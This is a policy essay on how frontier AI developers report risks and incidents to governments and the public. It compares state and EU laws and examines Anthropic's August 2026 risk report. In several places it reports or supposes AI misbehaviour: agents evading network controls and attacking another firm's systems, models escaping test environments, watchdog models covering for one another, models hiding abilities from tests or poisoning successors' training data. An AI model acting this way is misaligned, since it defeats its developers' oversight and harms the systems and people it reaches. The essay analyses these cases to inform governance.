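AI can do some of the reviewing. The essay on bootstrapped alignment describes a hypothetical system in which some AIs help with research, others study how those AIs work, and watchdogs look for deception, with another AI monitoring each one. The essay still calls for people to ask before each step whether the next generation is safe to run. Watchdogs built from the same model may miss the same problems, or even cover for one another, so someone has to test whether they catch deliberate violations.

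Automation could make a pause easier, because fewer employees would be idle or tempted to join a rival. But it would also weaken the staff as a check on management. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could force out directors because the company couldn't run without its staff. If AI agents do most of the engineering, executives can more easily ignore threats to resign, and fewer people will read the logs in which a problem first appears. California's law protects employees, so it doesn't cover AI agents. A company could still require any warning from an agent to go to internal audit as well as to the team using the agent.

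Once AI does much of the research, a company's chips supply labour as well as equipment. A safety team with 2% of the chips then has roughly 2% of the company's automated researchers, however many people are on the team.

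## What companies report to governments, and when

An engineer's warning can lead a company to fix a problem internally, but an emergency agency can't prepare for a stolen model that nobody has told it about. Governments mostly know only what developers report to them. A reporting rule has to specify what a company must report, who receives it, how often, and who else may read it. A more detailed report is more useful to officials, but also to a thief. A fast report reaches officials while they can still act, but the company may not yet know what happened.

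### Which information should go to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) addressed these choices before any American state had passed a law on them. Three of its ten authors did the work while at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what a developer might accept. It sorts safety-critical information into three groups.

| Information | Examples | Who receives it |
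|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, computing power, training data, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards | Alignment methods, monitoring, security standards, and occasions when procedures failed | Government, other developers and independent experts |

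The information is divided by commercial sensitivity. A rival could profit from a description of a training run, but every developer benefits from learning how a safeguard failed. An incident report sent to other companies would therefore describe the dangerous use of a model but leave out its architecture and training data. Kolt and colleagues admit that the groups overlap. For example, a new alignment method can be both a safeguard and a trade secret.

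Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. Independent experts in universities and civil society would read the reports on risks and safeguards and advise officials on what to ask for next. The government body needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence. Few agencies have all four, so a cybersecurity agency might take the reports on hacking and a biosecurity agency might take those on biology.

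Near misses may be the most valuable item in the table, because catastrophes are rare and most of what anyone can learn about them comes from events that could have ended worse. In 2024 the AI Incident Database, a public collection started by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only actual harm from deployed systems.

### Why companies hesitate

Developers have several reasons to tell governments little. A report might reveal trade secrets, embarrass the company, or give someone evidence for a lawsuit. A company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet. Companies also need staff to write good reports, and officials may lack the skill to use those reports.

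Kolt and colleagues offer remedies for most of these problems. Companies could remove their names from reports that go to competitors, though a competitor might guess the source from the tests described. Under a voluntary scheme, each developer could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a company with $800 billion in computing commitments. A legal scheme could give companies a safe harbour from liability arising from their reports and penalise false reports.

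If a company must hand over the results of every safety test, it has a reason to run fewer tests or less demanding ones. A safe harbour from liability removes only part of this incentive, because a bad result can still delay a launch. The law also has to require the tests themselves, or someone has to check how thoroughly the company tested.

Kolt and colleagues don't settle when companies should report. A report could be due a fixed number of days before or after a release, or whenever a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. Fixed deadlines are easy to enforce but can miss a sudden change, while a threshold works only if the company notices and admits that the model has reached it. The laws that followed require both regular reports and reports within a set time after an incident.

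### Three state laws and a European code

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it through *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (AI Law Wiki, *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws*, 2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

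All three states cover frontier developers, which they define as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 order that required developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. The states impose extra duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

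The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Even so, the European Commission expects the safety chapter of its code of practice to apply to only a few providers.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
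| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Regular filings by large developers (in the EU, by providers of models with systemic risk) | Summary of risks from internal use, every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement and audit | Model report before release, updated as risks change |
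| Deadline after an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

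The European penalty figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says that enforcement for models already on the market starts only in 2027.

Large developers also have to publish safety frameworks and release-day reports in all three states, which officials can read along with the public. The quarterly summaries, by contrast, are confidential. They cover catastrophic risks from a company's use of its own models, including models that no customer has seen. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state in writing in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York.

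The word "any" weakens this duty, because a California developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so a company that does few of them has little to report. The law partly closes this gap by requiring companies to explain in their published frameworks how they assess risks from internal use, and by penalising companies that break their own frameworks. But the company still designs the tests and writes the summary that the state receives.

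New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing, since the statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about the model. The contacts are still useful if officials need to reach the company urgently. New York's office can also write rules and may consider extra reporting requirements, such as a follow-up after an incident, so developers' duties there could grow without a new vote by the legislature.

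Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a yearly independent audit of whether each company it covers follows the law's transparency and framework rules. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company must send the state a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

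European officials can learn much more about the models themselves. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, before releasing a model, a company must submit a report on the risks it found, its safeguards, the model's behaviour and any outside evaluations. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the AI Office can also request detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and tests, which the company must keep for at least ten years after release. Of the four regimes, this one comes closest to covering the first group of information in Kolt and colleagues' scheme.

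None of them provides for sharing reports among developers. California will publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents every year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. If a safeguard fails at one company in February, a competitor with the same safeguard might first read about it 11 months later, in a summary with few details.

A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of up to $300 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million. Many companies would spend more than that on lawyers to contest the fine, so enforcement in the states will depend mostly on publicity.

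Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but earns little revenue therefore faces no fine under these laws if it fails to report.

### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, with four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
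- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last part of the definition can apply before anyone is harmed. The definition therefore excludes most near misses, which Kolt and colleagues wanted companies to report.

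The European code has a wider scope, and its deadlines vary more with the type of incident. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company has to report even if it only thinks it reasonably likely that the model was a cause.

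The first European report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company updates this report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses. State reports need only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and a short plain description. That is sensible for a 72-hour deadline, but no state requires a second report once the company understands what went wrong.

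Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* points out that the European code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The code sets a precise deadline for reporting a "serious" breach but doesn't define the threshold for "serious". Cautious companies will therefore report more than they need to, while reluctant ones can argue that an incident doesn't qualify.

### A theft discovered on 1 March

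Suppose a large developer has signed the European code and operates in all three states. On Monday 1 March 2027, its security team learns that an outsider copied the weights of its newest model a week earlier. The theft has not yet hurt anyone.

In Europe, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company has to report it by Saturday 6 March. The week before the company discovered the theft doesn't count toward the deadline.

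In California, New York and Illinois, the company owes no incident report, because stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If the model had instead copied itself out by deceiving the company, the company might owe a report under the fourth part of the definition.

The state deadlines start at noon on Wednesday 10 March, when the company learns that the thieves used the model to break into a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result.

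| Due by | What the company owes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | First report on the theft | EU AI Office |
| 11 March, noon | Warning, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police, under all three state laws |
| 12 March | First report on the hospital attack, if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | EU AI Office |
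| 13 March, noon | Incident report | New York's AI office, and both Illinois authorities |
| 20 March | First report on the death, if the 12 March report wasn't required | EU AI Office |
| 25 March | Incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| 3 April | First update on the theft, if the company reported on 6 March and has not resolved the incident | EU AI Office |
| 60 days after resolution | Final report | EU AI Office |

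The 24-hour rule is flawed because it can't require an emergency warning about stolen weights until someone has been harmed. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has injured or killed someone. No state required a warning during the nine days before the patient's death, when one could have helped hospitals prepare.

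None of the three reporting rules requires a company to call the police on 1 March. A sensible company would call anyway, but one whose lawyers worry about liability could wait, and a legal duty to report is meant for companies like that.

Without the injury condition, "unauthorised access" would include an employee who changed teams and opened a file with an old password, and agencies could receive many trivial reports. A narrower fix would be to require a report whenever a copy of the weights leaves the company's control, whether or not anyone has been hurt. California's legislators evidently considered a broader wording, because the whistleblower section of the same law also counts thefts that damage property.

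### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents before they signed the White House accord. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was public by 26 July at the latest, when Tech Policy Press released a podcast on it.

Neither California's law nor the European code required the three companies to tell the public. Incident reports under both go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. A company's public statement or silence therefore doesn't show whether it filed a report. California's first yearly summary could show how many incidents the state reviewed, but without names.

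It is doubtful whether California's law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident even to the state. The incident harmed computer systems, which rules out the two parts of the definition that depend on injury, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that counts as catastrophic. The remaining part covers deception. Agents that get around a network restriction have defeated a control, but the incident is reportable under this part only if they also used deceptive techniques against the developer and their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either side. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta raise the same question, since a model can leave its test environment without deceiving anyone.

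The European code fits these events better. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers a model's whole life, including before release. A company that has signed it would normally have to report an attack on another firm's systems within five days. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it would only have the Act's vaguer duty to report without undue delay. The Commission couldn't enforce these rules until 2 August, after OpenAI's agents had been caught.

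The laws also differ in when their deadlines start. In Europe, the five days start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which for OpenAI was probably July, the month of its audit. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. New York and Illinois are stricter, starting their 72 hours when the company learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. If the traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May was enough for a reasonable person to suspect an incident, the 72 hours could have started then, even though nobody at the company drew that conclusion.

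That wording is better because it gives companies a reason to investigate strange signals quickly. Under a rule based on actual awareness, a company can delay its report by investigating slowly. The drawback is that a court, years later, may easily see a pattern that was buried in thousands of alerts at the time.

None of the four regimes clearly requires a developer to warn the company whose systems its model has entered, although that warning would have been the most useful report for Hugging Face.

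### Government access up to 30 days before release

Officials who can test a model themselves depend much less on what the company chooses to report. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directs a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to create a framework for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that the arrangement is voluntary because a president can't create a licensing system without powers that Congress has already granted. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

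Events that summer made the arrangement look less voluntary. The government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected customers for two weeks. De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, writing that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

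The framework was due in early August. The White House decided to keep it secret, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. As a result, the public doesn't know:

- which capabilities make a model subject to review, or what evidence the NSA's director needs to decide that;
- when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension, and whether the company may release the model when they run out;
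- how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations that had early access to restricted models in August;
- whether a company can see the reasons for a decision or appeal against it;
- how many models the government has reviewed, and with what results.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. But De Mooy shows that the government can publish its rules while keeping its methods secret. For decades, American export controls have used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods have stayed classified. A developer could look up whether its product needed approval without learning how officials would attack it.

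De Mooy wants a similar public threshold for AI, but not one based on computing power alone, because a company can stay just under the limit or make a model more capable after training. She would also let a company release its model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This is her most important proposal because, without it, officials can extend a 30-day review for as long as they like, and a company that has promised customers a launch date has little choice but to accept their conditions.

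The secrecy also limits what anyone else can learn from the tests. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the government finds a dangerous weakness in one company's model, other developers and independent researchers may never hear about it.

Even a well-run review in the 30 days before launch would miss incidents, such as OpenAI's, that happen during training and testing. The states' quarterly summaries cover earlier internal use, but the officials who read them can't test the models.

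### Proposals for a federal reporting duty

Several bills would write reporting to the federal government into law. The Great American AI Act would combine transparency rules with independent audits and security tests. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the most specific proposal on timing. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Spending is a better test than revenue here because it would cover start-ups that the states can't fine. Each company would file a confidential quarterly report on how far AI has automated its own research and how well people still oversee that work, and would report any material change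 within four business days. The government would publish combined figures once a year and could order an examination if a filing or a whistleblower's report gave it cause.

The four-day rule addresses the main weakness of quarterly reports, which is that a lot can happen in three months. Under this plan, Anthropic would probably have had to tell a regulator within four business days that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, in a document written for people who assess AI risk rather than for potential investors, as its share-sale filing was.

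Someone must decide what is material, which is a common difficulty with plans like this. A company could judge each small step towards automation too minor to report, yet the steps could add up to a major change over a year. Standard measurements in the quarterly filings would help, because officials could see the trend even if no single change triggered a report.

A federal duty could also reduce duplication. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a growing patchwork, and in the March example the company has to write to at least five authorities about one theft. All three states allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule that the state has recognised. New York would still want a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

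Filing five similar reports is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. The burden is more serious in the first few days of a crisis, when the people who understand the incident are also the ones trying to stop it. A single form that all the authorities accept would save these people time without delaying any of the warnings.

### Reporting outside Europe and the United States

China has had reporting duties for longer than any of these jurisdictions. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two sets of rules from 2023. Companies that offer generative AI must stop illegal output or misuse when they detect it, correct the problem and promptly inform the authorities. Providers of synthetic media, such as deepfakes, must remove illegal or harmful content, keep records of it and report it to the Cyberspace Administration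 of China and other departments. These duties don't require an injury, so they start earlier than the American ones. But they focus on content and misuse, so they don't easily cover a model that quietly gets around its developer's controls.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or verifying companies' claims.

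The assessment used public information up to 31 August 2026 and did not poll governments or companies, so it may underrate countries with confidential arrangements. The American framework for access before release would be hard to score from public information. The assessment also measured whether arrangements exist, which is easier to establish than whether companies report honestly under them. The low figure is still believable because two of the three American state laws had not taken effect by the cut-off date.

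The World Internet Conference also found a particularly clear gap in how countries share risk information. Stolen weights can cross a border in minutes. If the hospital in the March example were in Brazil, none of the four regimes would clearly require the developer to tell the Brazilian government.

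## What companies tell the public and civil society

A journalist, an academic or a hospital choosing a model cannot read the confidential summaries that developers file with a state agency, and must rely on what developers publish. The law requires developers to publish some documents, such as safety frameworks, and they publish others by choice.

### What companies publish, and when

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
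|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk | When the company adopts or changes the rules |
| System card | One model, or a few released together, with tests, limits and safeguards | With a release |
| Risk report | The overall risk from the company's models, and its reasons for proceeding | At Anthropic, every three to six months |
| Roadmap update | Progress on the company's safety goals | When the company meets or changes a goal |
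| Incident account | What went wrong, why, and what the company is changing | After an event, usually at the company's discretion |

A developer may never publish a system card for a model it doesn't sell, even if its staff use the model heavily. A risk report can cover that model but may be months old when someone needs it. Anthropic therefore uses each document to fill gaps in the other. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeats the alignment risk rating from its August risk report and adds new test results. The company also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. In April 2026, it published a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview alone.

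Roadmap updates can contain little detail. That same month, Anthropic recorded that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards, but the update did not include the report's recommendations.

### Inside Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's 186-page report, published on 14 August, covers the models the company had released by 15 July, and internal models that could pose much greater risks than those it had analysed before. Anthropic's policy allows a cut-off up to 30 days before publication, and the company used all 30. The report therefore leaves out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the cut-off.

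The report revealed Model 2, a model Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, then the company's strongest released model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimates this is about a month of progress. The gap was wider on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of real problems from Anthropic's past research. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could fully replace its research staff.

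Anthropic assessed three threats: models that deliberately cause catastrophic harm, AI that automates research, and help with biological or chemical weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong explaining the report, points out that this is not a full list of AI's dangers. For deliberate harm, Anthropic examined eight pathways, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors, but left out honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that most of the trouble in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals, so an assessment limited to deliberate harm could miss the next such incident.

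Anthropic's case on deliberate harm consists of eight claims. It sorts misalignment into what the company knows about, what it doesn't know about but would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and what it doesn't know about and would appear only in certain situations. For each kind, it multiplies three things:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm the safeguards would miss

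Adding the three results gives the total risk. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. The case depends heavily on the first claim, that the models probably can't carry out complicated plans without leaving traces in their written reasoning or actions. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims fail if this one is wrong. The evidence comes largely from tests, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might hide them from the tests.

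Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz, who leaned towards "medium", notes that these labels have no strict definition. That makes the change hard to interpret. A limit stated as a yearly probability and a sum of money, as in Campos and colleagues' example, would at least be precise enough to debate.

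### Eleven months without filters

The report's most concrete disclosure concerns biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that block dangerous biological requests did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer got a warning.

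After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model search the transcripts. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

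The company published its February report while the filters were still off. It had not assessed the contractor platforms because it had not thought of them as a source of risk. In August it revised its February risk rating from very low to low. A regular reporting schedule gives a company an occasion to correct old claims even when it has nothing new to launch.

### Reasons for proceeding, and missing pages

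Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to explain whether the benefits of the company's work justify the risks. The August report covers the total risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add to that from other developers' models. It also includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company.

This is the hardest part of the report for outsiders to test, because nobody can measure how much worse off the world would be if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the answer. The filters are easier to check, since anyone with access to the transcripts can count how many they missed.

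Anthropic can redact material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or keep dangerous details from attackers. It promises to mark every redaction in the public version and to give at least 200 employees the full text. The marks don't always help much, as in its February report, where Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the title.

For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record justified. It also pointed out that some test material had leaked into training data, and that Anthropic had redacted an incident that was among the most informative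 about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway.

Mythos 5, a Claude model, was not an independent reviewer of an assessment of Claude models, as its review states. But it had access to the internal record, which most outside critics lack. Because of its review, the public knows that senior staff disagreed about raising the risk rating, and that one missing incident is worth asking about.

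### OpenAI's nearest equivalent

Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a collection of separate publications. System cards cover the models it releases, the Preparedness Framework sets out the rules, and occasional posts cover particular subjects, such as how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. The reports that its Safety Advisory Group reads before a release are probably closer in content to a risk report, but OpenAI writes them for its own decision-makers.

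A reader would have to combine these pieces to estimate the total risk from OpenAI's models, including those that only staff can use. METR filled part of this gap when it tested the most capable internal models of four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report*. For OpenAI, Google and Meta, the closest thing to a public risk report therefore came from an outside organization.

### What to disclose about internal use

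A company that writes its own risk report also chooses which questions to answer. California's law and the European code both call for information on how companies use their models internally, but neither specifies in much detail what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions.

Under one definition, a model counts as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems used for training. It counts even if the company also sells it, because a public product can still do great damage when it has access to the company's training systems.

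| Category | Sample questions | Risk of answering | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? How much of the company's internal AI use do they account for? | Rivals learn the company's research strategy and may speed up | Benchmark scores, and rough or delayed figures | Detailed computing figures, under a confidentiality agreement |
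| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they work without human direction for minutes, hours or days? | Rivals can copy the methods, and critics may object to weak supervision | A general list of tasks | Where in the training process the models work, and how independently |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitors? | Attackers or a misaligned model learn where the weaknesses are | Alignment methods and a redacted account of the safeguards | How the monitors work, and which attacks got past them |
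| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? | Poor procedures embarrass the company, or give rivals an excuse for their own | A summary of policies and reporting channels | Details of staff access and audits |

Private reports would go to regulators and trusted assessors. Companies can already publish much of what belongs in the public version. For example, Anthropic has disclosed that it tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before wide internal use, and that staff using the model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch bad behaviour. Companies can usually describe the methods without helping anyone get around the safeguards.

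Private reporting doesn't remove every cost, because a regulator may still find a company's practices alarming.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report to an extra chapter in a system card, because staff use models for research all year and not only before a launch. A company would publish one every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. If little had changed, it could mostly confirm its previous argument. For companies that can't answer every question, they suggest starting with four:

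- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Anthropic's August report does fairly well on the first three. On the fourth, Mowshowitz inferred from the report's account of automated reviews that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review. A percentage would have been more useful, especially if Anthropic published it in every report, so that readers could see whether human review was gradually disappearing.

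Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify such reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because written claims can be held against a company later. That seems optimistic, because this could happen long after a reassuring claim has made a launch or share sale easier. An honest company can also be wrong, as Anthropic was in February about a risk it hadn't thought of. Better questions would have helped in that case only if one had been about contractors.

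### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments have tried a common questionnaire. The G7 group of large economies began the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Participants answer 39 questions in seven sections:

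1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about AI systems;
4. governance and incident management;
5. labelling AI-generated content;
6. safety research and investment;
7. benefits to society.

The OECD publishes the answers and encourages organisations to update them every year. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the Brookings Institution, that 24 organisations had taken part by late November 2025. Nine were from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. They ranged from developers of large models to telecoms companies and consultants. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

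The reports varied in length and scope, which made them hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on a particular model, and ten did some of each. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so an organisation could say it did something without explaining how. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

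Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave vague answers or linked to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that these companies may prefer to control what they disclose through their own publications. Links can also make changes hard to track, because a company can rewrite the linked page.

Bogen and colleagues still think the questionnaire is useful, because it can help a company find gaps in its own rules and its customers can use the answers to judge a supplier. They recommend different questions for developers and for companies that only use AI, some minimum answers, more numbers, and a note of which claims an outsider has audited. They also suggest that governments and large customers favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts. This may be the most practical proposal, because companies currently gain little by giving more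 revealing answers than their competitors. Even among the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

### What civil society can do with these documents

A detailed report, unlike a one-page assurance, lets outsiders check whether a company's conclusions follow from its evidence. Mowshowitz worked through Anthropic's August report claim by claim and became slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. But his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately because it had disclosed so much.

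Outsiders can also compare what a company expected with what happened. Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour with its admission that models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs before anyone noticed. The two claims concern different systems, but the comparison is a fair reason to doubt that confidence.

Campaigners can use a company's own warnings to put pressure on it. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement about the company's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, in *AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter. The sale still went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, but the statement may influence legislators or people deciding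 where to work.

Published documents could also become evidence in court. Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A company that has described a danger in detail can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen it, so its lawyers may want future descriptions to be vaguer.

### Consultation and replies

Most of this communication goes one way. Anthropic usually seeks feedback on a draft risk report from "trusted external parties" it chooses, but the procedure has no step for public comment. Even invited reviewers may need permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR. It did neither, and they made only minor changes after the company's comments. METR's later agreement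 with Anthropic removed the veto.

Developers have consulted the public about how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its rules for its models. Neither exercise gave the public a say in whether to train or release a model that might be dangerous.

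The OECD piloted its questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and took comments from companies, academics and civil society before the launch.

Companies sometimes respond to critics. Anthropic reworded its policy on pauses after readers found it unclear, and prepared changes to its argument about automated research after METR criticised it. Both responses depended on the company's goodwill. A better model is the procedure American agencies generally follow for new regulations, in which they publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. A developer could easily do this for its safety framework, which is rarely urgent. It would be harder for a risk report, because the contents would go out of date during a long comment period.

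Advisory groups could do some of this work, but a company's own overseers aren't a substitute for civil society. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody outside the company elected the trustees to speak for the public.

### What openness achieves and what it costs

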